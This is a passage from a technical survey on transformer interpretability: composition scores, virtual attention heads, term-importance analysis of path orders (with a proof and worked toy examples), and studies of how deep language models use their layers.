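In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the singular value decomposition to repair the composition score instead of replacing it. They started with connections in GPT-2 small that other researchers had found by running the model on sentences with a repeated name. A head in the fourth layer detects that a name has occurred before. Inhibition heads in the eighth and ninth layers read this signal through their values and pass it on. A mover head in the tenth layer reads their output through its queries, attends less to the repeated name, and copies the other name. The link from the fourth-layer head to an inhibition head is V-composition, so the pair forms a virtual head.

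The ordinary composition score did not reliably rank these known connections above random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split the earlier head into its 64 components and scored them separately. For a single component the strength cancels, and the score becomes

||W' u_j||_F / ||W'||_F

Each component's score measures how strongly the later head responds to one writing direction. The squared score of the whole head is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their shares p_j, so one narrow connection is easy to miss. If one of 64 equally strong components scores 0.1 and the rest are at the chance level of 0.036, the whole head scores 0.038.

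The separate scores were much clearer. Each inhibition head has one component that connects to the mover head far more strongly than the others. In one inhibition head, that component's score is five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate detector connects to the inhibition heads through two components, and on sequences of random tokens these two directions separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well. Merullo and colleagues call such connections low-rank communication channels, in which one head passes another a signal of one or two dimensions through the 768-dimensional residual stream.

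They tested the channels by editing the weights and measuring the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the best-connected component of one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14 percent, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. Keeping only the best-connected component in each inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. This supports the objection that the ordinary score gives too much weight to the strongest directions, since the signal does not travel along them.

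For the duplicate detector, they added vectors from its two-dimensional channel to the stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads. This changed which name the mover head avoided, but adding vectors from two other components of the same head did not. The experiment shows that later heads respond to the signal, but it doesn't isolate the virtual head, because any later component can read the added vector.

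The method found no dominant component in the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, a kind of connection the original score had detected in small models. A plausible reason is that induction has to transmit the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes many dimensions, while signaling that a name is repeated takes only one or two. Splitting heads into components suits connections that use few dimensions, and the Projection Kernel suits those that use many.

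Merullo and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge of the circuit. Starting from a known inhibition component, they could recover much of the name circuit from the weights. When they searched for new connections to the mover head, they found a ninth-layer head with a high score. On average, adding a vector along the ninth-layer head's writing direction slightly raised the mover head's attention to the expected tokens, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.

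Newer architectures complicate these measures. Rotary position embeddings act between W_Q and W_K, so Merullo and colleagues could not compute Q- and K-composition scores for models that use them. V-composition is unaffected because the values are not rotated. But many recent models share one value matrix among several heads, and Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that this produces ties between heads.

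### Carrying a head's output through intervening layers

All these scores multiply the two heads' matrices directly, ignoring any computation between the heads. In a deep model, normalization rescales the earlier head's output, and the MLPs and attention layers in between also read that output and produce outputs that depend on it.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) include these changes in a composition score. They studied four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters that switch to a wrong multiple-choice answer after reading a persuasive passage. In each model, one or two heads copy whichever answer option they attend to, and a single direction u in the residual stream largely controls where they attend. The researchers wanted to find which earlier heads write along u.

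To carry an earlier head's output forward, they used a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It gives the change in the later head's input that follows from a small change in the earlier head's output at the same token. They averaged it over 7,813 token positions in ordinary text. If J is this average and B = J W_OV1, the score is

||uᵀB|| / ||B||_F

The square of the score is the fraction of the carried output's squared size that lies along u. High scores were generally concentrated several layers before the copying heads, with lower scores in the layers immediately before those heads. Replacing activations in one layer at a time had the largest effects in broadly the same regions as the high scores. Sun and colleagues base their causal claims on these replacement experiments and use the score only to describe how the matrices line up.

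Their score concerns keys, but keys and values are computed from the same input, so the same J could connect an earlier head to a later value matrix. Using J means the estimate no longer comes from the weights alone, because J is an average over one collection of text. J also describes only small changes and omits any route on which an intervening head moves the signal to another token.

### What no weight score can measure

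Scores computed from the weights measure only a virtual head's matrix, not its attention pattern. Suppose an earlier head writes useful information at commas, and a later head can read it but attends only to names. Their V-composition score may be high even though the later head never moves that information. The weight in A2A1 then falls elsewhere, often on the first token, which many heads attend to when no other token is relevant and where their value vectors tend to be small.

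The directions that matter also change with the text, which a fixed number for each pair of heads can't represent. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) split GPT-2 small's attention scores on individual sentences into singular components. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 components accounted for a score, and often only two or three, but these components varied with the input.

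A weight score also cannot establish that a virtual head improves predictions. The loss depends on the correct next token and on all the other terms in the logits, so a strong virtual head may raise a logit that is already high enough or cancel a useful signal, while a weak one may provide a small correction that nothing else supplies. Testing a single connection requires removing it and running the model.

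Small scores also don't rule out an important combined effect from many virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues recognized this problem in their own model, so they measured how much the loss changed when they removed all 144 virtual heads at once.

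## Measuring how much each path length lowers the loss

Ablation normally acts on something the model computes and stores, but the model never computes a virtual head's output separately. The residual stream that a layer-2 head reads is already the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all twelve layer-1 heads, and the head multiplies this whole sum by W_OV2 at once. The vector it writes at each position is therefore the sum of its own term and the terms of its twelve virtual heads.

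Zeroing either of the two real heads removes too much, because it also removes that head's own term and its eleven other virtual heads. In principle, a researcher could run the model in its expanded form, computing each of the 169 terms separately, and leave some out. Elhage and colleagues rejected this because it would be very slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models.

The method measures the effect of all paths of the same order together, where order is the number of attention heads a path passes through. It limits paths to a maximum order, measures the loss, then raises the maximum by one and measures again. The drop in loss is the marginal effect of the paths of the newly allowed order.

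### The algorithm

The model runs several times on the same text, and each run uses values saved from the run before:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns in place of new ones. Save the output of each head, but add zero to the residual stream instead. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved for that head on the previous run. Record the loss.
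4. Repeat step 3, raising the order by one each time, until the loss equals that of the normal run.

In step 2, every head adds zero to the residual stream, so the stream contains only the embedding at every layer, and the logits come from the direct path alone. Each head still computes an output from the embedding, and the saved output is that head's single-head term before unembedding.

Step 3 adds these saved outputs to the stream, so the recorded loss is that of the direct path plus all single heads. During this run the layer-2 heads read a stream that includes the layer-1 outputs, so the new outputs they save also contain the virtual heads. These new outputs don't affect the logits until the next run. The method needs this delay because the frozen run would just reproduce the full model if the heads added their new outputs immediately.

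Write loss(n) for the loss when the stream contains all paths through at most n heads. The reduction from order n is then

loss(n−1) − loss(n)

The direct path has order zero, so there is no lower order to compare it with. A natural reference is a model with no terms, which gives every token the same logit and so has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Elhage and colleagues point out that freezing the attention patterns restricts the measurement to V-composition. If the induction heads computed new patterns while the layer-1 outputs were missing from the residual stream, they would no longer attend to the right tokens, and the loss would rise. That increase would come from a failure of K-composition, but the comparison would include it in the virtual heads' contribution. With frozen patterns, the induction heads attend to the same positions at every cap, and only the content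 they read there can change.

### Why each run adds exactly one order

Let H_l stand for the whole of layer l with its patterns frozen:

H_l = Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h

Here h runs over the heads of the layer. Let x_0 be the embedded text, and let r_l^(k) be the total output that layer l saves in round k, where round 1 is the run that adds zeros. In round k the layer reads the embedding plus whatever the earlier layers saved in the previous round:

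r_l^(k) = H_l (x_0 + Σ_{j<l} r_j^(k−1)), with r_j^(0) = 0

We can prove by induction on k that r_l^(k) is the sum of all paths that end in layer l and pass through 1 to k heads, with each path appearing exactly once.

For k = 1, the sum inside the bracket is zero, so r_l^(1) = H_l x_0. H_l is a sum over the heads of layer l, so r_l^(1) has one term per head, and these terms are all the single-head paths that end at layer l.

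Now suppose the claim holds for k−1. Since H_l is linear, it can act on each part of the bracket separately:

r_l^(k) = H_l x_0 + Σ_{j<l} H_l r_j^(k−1)

The term H_l x_0 again supplies the single-head paths. Removing the final head from any longer path that ends in layer l leaves a shorter path that ends in exactly one earlier layer j. By assumption, r_j^(k−1) contains this shorter path once if it has at most k−1 heads, and otherwise not at all. Applying H_l puts the final head back. So r_l^(k) contains each path of two to k heads once and nothing longer, which completes the proof.

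In a three-layer model the saved outputs are as follows, with every entry acting on x_0:

| Round | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H_1 | H_2 | H_3 |
| 2 | H_1 | H_2 + H_2H_1 | H_3 + H_3H_1 + H_3H_2 |
| 3 | H_1 | H_2 + H_2H_1 | H_3 + H_3H_1 + H_3H_2 + H_3H_2H_1 |

Layer 1 is complete after one round, layer 2 after two and layer 3 after three. In a model with L layers, nothing changes after round L, because no path can pass through more than L heads. Adding the outputs of that round must therefore give the same loss as the normal run, which provides a check on the code. The procedure is known as Jacobi iteration, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly inserting the previous estimate. It usually approaches the solution gradually, but here it reaches it after L rounds because each layer depends only on earlier ones.

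The proof uses linearity once, when H_l acts on each part of the stream separately. This step is valid in a model without MLPs or normalization because freezing the attention patterns makes H_l linear. Layer normalization would rescale the stream by a different factor in each run, so the equality would hold only if the researcher froze those factors too.

### The cost

Measuring every order in a model with L layers takes L + 2 runs: the normal run, the run with zeros, and one run for each order from 1 to L. The run for order L is optional because the normal run already gives its loss. Each run takes time roughly proportional to L, so the total time grows roughly with the square of L. An attention-only model with as many layers as GPT-2 small (12) would need 14 runs.

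The same model has about 2.3 × 10^13 paths. At a microsecond each, computing them one after another would take about 270 days for a single text. Testing just the 9,504 two-head paths one at a time would take thousands of runs, while the algorithm gets their joint effect from four runs. Its main requirement is memory. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the patterns of 144 heads hold about 151 million numbers, which must stay available throughout.

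The saving comes from never separating paths of equal order. A variant that needs only a single pass makes this easier to see. It splits the residual stream into parts s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, where s_m holds everything that has passed through exactly m heads. At each layer, the model computes its attention patterns from the sum of the parts, as usual, and then updates every part from the old values:

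s_m ← s_m + H_l s_(m−1)

At the end of the model, adding up the parts one by one gives the logits for every cap. Layer l has only l nonempty parts to act on, so a 12-layer model performs 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 layer operations. A normal run takes 12, and the 14-run version takes 168. Repeated runs are easier to program, however, because they only require swapping activations, without changing the model's code.

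Finding which individual paths matter requires a different kind of search. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the k strongest paths of a network without computing all of them. The algorithm builds paths one unit at a time. For each partial path, it calculates an upper bound on the contribution of any complete path that starts that way, then extends the one with the highest bound. Once a complete path's exact contribution exceeds every remaining bound, no unexamined path can be stronger.

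The method worked on a laptop for a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about 10^28 paths. The observed running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, but the worst case could be far slower. Liu and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, ranking paths by their contribution to the output, not by their effect on a loss.

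A list of the strongest paths can also miss a large group of weak paths that matter together. Term-importance analysis would detect such a group but could not identify the paths in it.

### An example with two weights

A toy model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It has two layers with one head each, its residual stream is a single number, and the text has one position. Each head gives that position an attention weight of 1, so each head's output is the stream's value times the head's OV weight. The embedding is x_0 = 1, and the OV weights are 0.5 and 2.

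Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and let x, the final value of the stream, be the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the wrong one. The softmax gives the correct token probability 1/(1 + e^−x), so the loss is ln(1 + e^−x). With no terms, x is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

In the normal run, layer 1 turns 1 into 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and layer 2 turns 1.5 into 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. The frozen runs build up to the same value:

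| Terms included | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Final x | Loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0 | 0.693 | – |
| direct path | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.380 |
| plus single heads | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.0298 | 0.284 |
| plus virtual head | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.0110 | 0.0187 |

In the run with zeros, both heads read only the embedding, and their outputs, 0.5 and 2, are saved. In the next run, these values are added to the stream, so layer 2 reads 1.5 and its saved output becomes 3. The extra 1 is the virtual head's contribution, 2 × 0.5 × 1, and it reaches the output one run later. The single-pass variant gives the same result. Its parts start as (1, 0, 0), become (1, 0.5, 0) after layer 1, and end as (1, 2.5, 1).

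Zeroing the layer-1 head in the ordinary way leaves x = 1 + 2 = 3 and a loss of 0.0486, an increase of 0.0375. This is twice the increase from removing only the virtual head, because it also removes the layer-1 head's direct contribution of 0.5.

The virtual head and the direct path each add 1 to x, but the direct path lowers the loss about twenty times as much. The correct token already has a probability of 97 percent before the virtual head is included, so little loss remains to remove. A small reduction in loss therefore doesn't imply a small contribution to the logits.

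Adding an order of terms can raise the loss. With OV weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the two single-head terms cancel and leave x at 1, but the virtual head subtracts 0.25, which raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.387. In a trained model, a layer-2 head may also remove something that a layer-1 head wrote to the residual stream. The unwanted output is still there at order one, so the drop in loss at order two includes the benefit of removing it.

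### What the measurement found in two layers

Elhage and colleagues had decided to set the virtual heads aside based on composition scores that later turned out to be wrong. They used the algorithm to check that decision, and the results supported it because the virtual heads had only a small marginal effect on the loss. The virtual heads make up 144 of the model's 169 terms, but nearly all of the improvement in loss came from the direct path and the 24 single-head terms. Elhage and colleagues then divided the single-head terms by layer and concluded that the twelve second-layer terms were the ones to concentrate on to understand this model. Each of these terms formally resembles a head in a one-layer model.

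That resemblance is misleading in one respect. The second-layer terms use the attention patterns of the complete model, and the induction heads' patterns depend on a first-layer previous-token head. The analysis still credits the resulting improvement entirely to the second layer, because it counts only the direct effect of first-layer heads on the logits.

There is also more than one way to divide the loss reduction by layer. One is to add only one layer's saved outputs to the embedding. In the two-weight example, this gives x = 1.5 for layer 1, which lowers the loss by 0.112, and x = 3 for layer 2, which lowers it by 0.265. Together the two heads lower the loss by 0.284, less than the sum of the separate reductions, because the loss flattens as the prediction improves.

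Some virtual heads could still be important individually even though their total effect is small. The total combines 144 terms, some of which may raise the loss while others lower it. It is also averaged over all the tokens in the test text, so a virtual head that helped greatly on one token in ten thousand would barely change it. Such exceptions would not change the main conclusion that ignoring V-composition loses little when explaining the model's overall performance.

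Elhage and colleagues did not extend the conclusion to larger models. They also stressed that the result does not apply to Q- and K-composition, which the frozen attention patterns preserve at every step.

### Isolating composition through queries and keys

Variants of the algorithm could measure Q- or K-composition, as Elhage and colleagues mention without working one out. In a two-layer model, a version for K-composition might go as follows:

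1. Run the model normally, and save the queries and values of every layer-2 head and the outputs of the layer-1 heads.
2. Run it again, but compute the layer-2 keys from the embedding alone, together with the usual position information. Use the saved queries and values, and let the softmax produce new attention patterns.
3. Subtract the normal loss from the new one.

The layer-1 outputs still reach the logits directly, and the saved values still carry V-composition. Only the route from layer-1 heads into layer-2 keys is gone. Swapping the roles of queries and keys gives the same test for Q-composition. In a deeper model, a researcher could let the keys read outputs saved on the previous run, as in the original algorithm, and raise the number of permitted steps one at a time.

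These variants give well-defined differences in loss, but because of the softmax, the differences no longer correspond to separate terms in the logits. Computing the keys from the embedding alone removes the K-composition part of the attention score and the part that combines Q- and K-composition. Computing the queries from the embedding alone removes the Q-composition part and the same combined part. Adding the two differences would therefore count the combined part twice, so the sum doesn't measure the effect on the loss of removing all composition from the scores.

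*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a similar experiment on a different two-layer attention-only model, which has eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a model works by replacing every input that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The experiment applies this method to the two induction heads in the model's second layer.

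The test examples are texts that end in tokens after which induction tends to be especially helpful. On these the intact model has a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads read only the unrelated text, the loss rises to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the induction heads contribute, and each experiment measures how much of it the model recovers when the heads receive the true text through certain routes only:

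| Restriction on the induction heads | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Values use only the embedding | 90% |
| Keys use only what the previous-token head brings from the preceding token | 79% |
| Queries use only the embedding | 51% |
| All three restrictions | 35% |

The test of the values is the closest to term-importance analysis. It replaces what the first-layer heads contribute to the induction heads' values and keeps the induction heads' attention patterns unchanged, so it disrupts exactly the virtual heads that end in an induction head. This raises the loss by about 0.005 nats, or 10 percent of the gap.

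Most of that small effect involves no movement between positions. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which alters its representation in a predictable way. When the experimenters included this average alteration in the values, the recovery rose to 97 percent. In such a virtual head, the first-layer head changes the form of the information at its current position, and only the induction head moves it. Virtual heads that move information twice account for at most the remaining 3 percent, or less than 0.002 nats.

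Queries and keys were much more sensitive. Restricting the queries to the embedding lost about half of the gap, so the induction heads rely heavily on what the first layer contributes to their queries. This is partly because three first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token, wherever they occur in the text. All copies have the same embedding, so these heads write nearly the same thing as they would if they attended only to the current position. The experimenters revised the hypothesis to treat the three heads as attending only to the current position, and to let the queries use information from the last three tokens. This raised the recovery for queries to 97 percent. The keys also needed information from the last three tokens, which suggests that the induction heads match on more than one preceding token.

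The test of the keys keeps the connection to the previous-token head and replaces everything else. It shows that this connection supplies most of the useful input to the keys, but it doesn't measure how much K-composition contributes. The three restrictions lose 10, 21 and 49 points when applied separately, a total of 80, but only 65 when applied together, so the effects aren't additive here either.

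*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* agrees with the 2021 measurement that V-composition is minor in a two-layer model, but it covers only the virtual heads that end in two particular heads, on tokens chosen to favour induction. It also replaces information with information from another text, while term-importance analysis removes terms outright. Its results on Q-composition differ from the composition scores of the 2021 model, which showed no significant Q-composition. The two models may differ in their Q-composition, or a score computed from weights may miss a connection that the loss depends on.

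### Later work on the same question

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the term-importance measurement on another small attention-only model. Later accounts mostly restate the original result. For instance, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) reports that virtual heads contribute very little but presents no new data. It also reverses the procedure by describing the head outputs as progressively zeroed. In the original measurement, the first frozen run sets all of them to zero, and later runs restore paths of increasing length.

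Anthropic researchers have since applied a related measure to single connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from 2026, examines a one-layer transformer with an MLP and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the MLP with more interpretable units, called features, and multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They call a weight helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. They also estimated how strongly each weight, helpful or harmful, affects the output probabilities, and called this its effectiveness.

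Large virtual weights were often useless. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. This is good evidence from a trained model that the size of a virtual weight doesn't reliably predict its effect on the loss. The researchers also found that a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so determining even the sign of its average effect takes a lot of text. The average effect of the virtual heads could be small because they, too, help on some tokens and hurt on others.

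A model with one layer has no two-head paths, so the experiment can't confirm or contradict the 2021 result, but it does illustrate why Elhage and colleagues were right to test their virtual heads as a group. Deleting the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The additional 15 percent were still among the less effective weights, yet deleting them raised the loss about nine times as much as deleting all the weights below them.

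## Longer paths in deeper models with MLPs and normalization

Virtual heads barely lowered the loss in the two-layer model, which had no MLPs. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, each with an MLP, and normalizes the residual stream every time a layer reads it. Paths in such a model can be far longer, but MLPs and normalization interfere with the algebra that defines them.

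### Where an MLP stops the expansion

If a head's attention pattern is frozen, applying the head to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the outputs. This is not true of an MLP, because each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GeLU, a smooth variant.

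Suppose two paths each add 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5. With both paths present, the input is 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.5. With either path alone, the input is −0.5 and the output is zero. The 0.5 can't be split into a share for each path, because neither path produces any output without the other.

The input to the activation function can still be expanded. For a one-layer model whose MLP follows its attention heads, Elhage and colleagues write the neurons' inputs as

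(Id ⊗ W_I W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_I W_OV^h W_E) t

Here W_I is the first matrix of the MLP. The formula is the same as for the logits of a one-layer model, with W_I in place of W_U. Each row of W_I W_E shows how strongly each vocabulary token excites or inhibits one neuron when it is the current token. The matrix W_I W_OV^h W_E gives the same information for tokens that head h attends to. In a deeper model, virtual heads add more terms, so a path through two heads can end at a neuron instead of a logit.

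The output side of the last MLP is also simple, because its neurons affect the logits through a fixed matrix, apart from the final normalization. But neurons in later layers also take the outputs of earlier MLPs as input, and those contributions don't expand into separate terms for each token.

### How normalization links the terms

Layer normalization can be folded into neighbouring weights except for its division by the standard deviation of the vector's entries. This division scales the whole vector by a factor that depends on every term in it.

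A stream made of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4 has length 5. If a simplified normalization rescales the stream to length 1, the next layer receives the parts at lengths 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher deletes the second part before normalization, the next layer receives the first at length 1. Deleting one path has strengthened the other by two thirds, although neither passes through the other. Term-importance analysis would have the same problem in its run with zeros, where normalization would scale up the embedding.

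Recording the factors on a normal run and reusing them removes this effect. Let D_l be a diagonal matrix with the recorded factor for each position at layer l, and let D_f hold the factors of the final normalization before the unembedding. The attention pattern of a two-head virtual head then changes from A2A1 to

D_f A2 D_2 A1 D_1

A path through n heads is therefore multiplied by n + 1 factors, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a variable reweighting of the path terms. They note that this makes paths through different layers harder to compare. A virtual head from layers 3 and 5 may have a larger OV matrix than one from layers 30 and 40 and still contribute less, because the two are scaled by different factors.

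### Freezing the activations as well

A researcher can make even an MLP linear on a single text by recording the ratio of each neuron's output to its input at every position, then using these ratios as constant multipliers. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 if it wasn't. With attention patterns, normalization factors and ratios all frozen, the model again reproduces its original logits as a sum of paths.

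Deeper models with MLPs have many more paths. In a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, a path has 13 options at each of the 12 attention layers (one of the 12 heads or none) and two at each MLP (through it or around it). Ignoring biases, that makes 26^12 paths, about 9.5 × 10^16, which is 4,096 times as many as with attention alone.

The frozen sum describes the normal run correctly but can mispredict what happens when a path is removed. In the example above, the neuron was active, so its recorded ratio is 1. Deleting one of the two paths from the frozen model makes the neuron output 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but the real neuron would output zero because a ReLU can't produce negative values. Freezing the ratios leaves out how paths switch neurons on and off, just as freezing attention patterns leaves out how earlier heads influence where later heads attend.

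Another option is to freeze the complete output of every MLP and treat it as an extra input alongside the token embeddings. This keeps the paths through heads simple, but the analysis then treats the heads' effects on the MLP outputs as fixed instead of tracing them. Attribution graphs, which replace the MLPs with more interpretable features, also freeze parts of the model to get linear paths.

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) split up non-linear models without freezing them, treating each attention layer or MLP as one block. If every block were linear, a model with L blocks would be an exact sum of 2^L paths. With non-linear blocks, the exact sum has only L + 1 terms: the embedding and one output per block. Each block's output depends on the whole residual stream before it.

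Chen and colleagues divide a block's output among the parts of its input using truncated Taylor series, which approximate a function near a point by its value and derivatives there. They expand the block around each part separately, take a weighted average of the results, and assign the rest of the output to a remainder. The remainder doesn't have to shrink as the series gets longer. In the ReLU example, the function is flat at zero around either path's contribution alone, so the expansion gives zero at every order and the remainder is the full output of 0.5. They therefore present the result as a way to rewrite a model rather than approximate it. In experiments with GPT, Llama and OLMo models, the logits from the expanded paths could point in nearly the same direction as the model's own, but nothing guarantees this.

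### Testing paths of different lengths

Dong and colleagues made an early attempt to measure which path lengths matter, and had a theoretical reason to expect long paths to be weak. They proved that in a network of attention layers without a residual stream or MLPs, the vectors at all positions become identical extremely quickly as depth grows. Attention averages over positions, which reduces the differences between them. The attention scores depend on those differences twice, through the queries and the keys, so every position soon attends in nearly the same way. Ignoring constants, each layer cubes the size of the differences. A difference of 0.5 would fall to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and seven billionths after three.

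Dong and colleagues infer from this that a network with a residual stream relies heavily on short paths. This inference is looser than the theorem, because the patterns along a path are computed from the complete stream, where positions still differ, so the cubing argument doesn't carry over directly. Multiplying many patterns together still blurs them, but that alone is slower.

They tested the idea on three tasks, training a small network normally on each:

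| Task | Network | Accuracy of length-1 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences | 6 layers, 2 heads per layer, width 250 | above 0.8 |
| Sort 8 letters drawn from an alphabet of 10 | 6 layers, 2 heads per layer, width 48 | above 0.6 |
| Decide which of 10 points lie on the outer boundary of the set | 6 layers, 3 heads per layer, width 84 | above 0.65 |

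After training, they drew a random set of paths of one length, computed each path's output from its chain of attention patterns and weight matrices, and predicted the labels from the normalized sum of these outputs alone. They repeated this five times for each of several set sizes. Accuracy fell as paths got longer, and the longer paths did little better than guessing. Paths of length zero, which can't use information from other positions, carried no useful information about the tasks. The decline also appeared in networks of other sizes.

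Sampling may account for part of the decline. The path-counting formula gives 12 paths of length 1 and 240 of length 4 for the two-head networks. Ten random paths would cover most of the length-1 paths but only one in 24 of the length-4 paths.

A more serious problem is that the test measures the paths in isolation. If the short paths already give the right answer on most inputs and the long ones only correct the remaining mistakes, the long paths alone would score close to chance, yet removing them from the full network would cause errors. Term-importance analysis avoids this problem because it measures each order with all the shorter paths present. The tasks also have little in common with predicting text. Sorting eight letters may require nothing like finding the subject of the previous clause, one of the uses Elhage and colleagues imagined for virtual heads. The experiment shows that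 short paths can be enough for much of a small network's accuracy, but it provides little evidence about language models.

The idea that short paths dominate comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) viewed residual networks as collections of paths that either pass through or skip each block. They removed parts of trained networks with 110 and 200 layers and concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another. A typical path in the 110-layer network passes through about 55 layers, but they found that most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep.

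Every block is effectively linear for very small changes, so the gradient splits exactly into exponentially many paths. Chen and colleagues point out that the network's output doesn't split this way. Veit and colleagues' figure therefore describes which paths drive training, not how much each path contributes to the finished network's accuracy.

### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

More recent studies examine more broadly how much the computation in a large language model's later layers depends on earlier layers. This is relevant to virtual heads because V-composition is one form of this dependence.

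Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They ran each problem normally, then ran it again while skipping one layer s, so that the stream after layer s equalled the stream before it. For every later layer l, they compared what the layer added to the stream in the two runs:

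||(normal output of l) − (output of l without s)|| / ||normal output of l||

The effect of skipping a layer was measured as the maximum over all positions and problems, so even a rare dependence would show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers substantially. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, though it affected the final predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore seem to make important adjustments that are largely independent of one another.

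The difference was sharper when the researchers skipped the layer only up to some position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few at the top. Layers in the second half mostly refine the prediction for the current token and rarely produce intermediate results that other positions use.

The experiment measures the total influence, including composition through queries, keys, values and MLPs. If that total is weak, the virtual heads involved are probably weak too, unless other effects cancel theirs. But this applies only to pairs whose earlier head is in the second half of the model. In an 80-layer model, that is 780 of the 3,160 pairs of layers, or about a quarter. The rest start in the first half, where the same experiment found strong dependence.

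Csordás and colleagues also ran a more local test, which comes closer to isolating a direct connection. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread through the layers in between. For most pairs of layers, this had little effect on later positions, but for a few the effect was strong, as one would expect from mechanisms such as induction heads. The layers in these pairs weren't always close together. The test still doesn't separate virtual heads from Q- and K-composition, because the later layer computes new attention patterns from the altered input.

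If models combined intermediate results step by step, they should use late layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its effect on later computation, and compared the average across difficulty levels of mathematics problems and across questions requiring different numbers of reasoning steps. With 20 examples per level, they found no increase. They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. However, small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer design doesn't by itself prevent models from doing this.

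Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer at which a model stops building up new information and starts refining its prediction. One measure finds the point where layers' outputs change from opposing the existing stream to reinforcing it. The other two apply the unembedding to the stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. They find where the resulting prediction has come at least halfway to the final one, or where its five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the final five. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the transition occurred at these fractions of the model's depth:

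| Model | Layers | Change of direction | Halfway to final prediction | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction stays roughly constant as models grow. The first measure supports this better than the other two, which rise with size. The measures also disagree by up to 18 layers in the largest model, so "effective depth" depends a good deal on how it is defined. The researchers acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. On GSM8K, the second measure puts the transition at layer 1 for one small model and at layer 22 for a closely related one. They found no consistent increase in effective depth on harder problems or in models trained to reason at length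 before answering, which suggests that the reasoning models gain from writing more intermediate text rather than from deeper computation per token.

The number of layers needed may still vary between tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early layers mostly favour frequent words and later layers replace these guesses with ones that fit the context. When a factual answer spans several tokens, the first token needs more layers than the rest. An average over all tokens could hide long paths that matter mainly for such tokens.

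### Computation that needs several layers at once

A study from November 2026 gives a less modest picture of cooperation between layers. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate what a group of layers produces only when all of them are present. Write g_i(h) for what layer i adds when it reads the stream h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, the joint part is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

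The term for two layers is the difference that layer i's output makes to layer j's output. The term for three layers is the result with all three, minus the results for each pair, plus the results for each single layer, minus the original stream. Larger groups follow the same alternating pattern.

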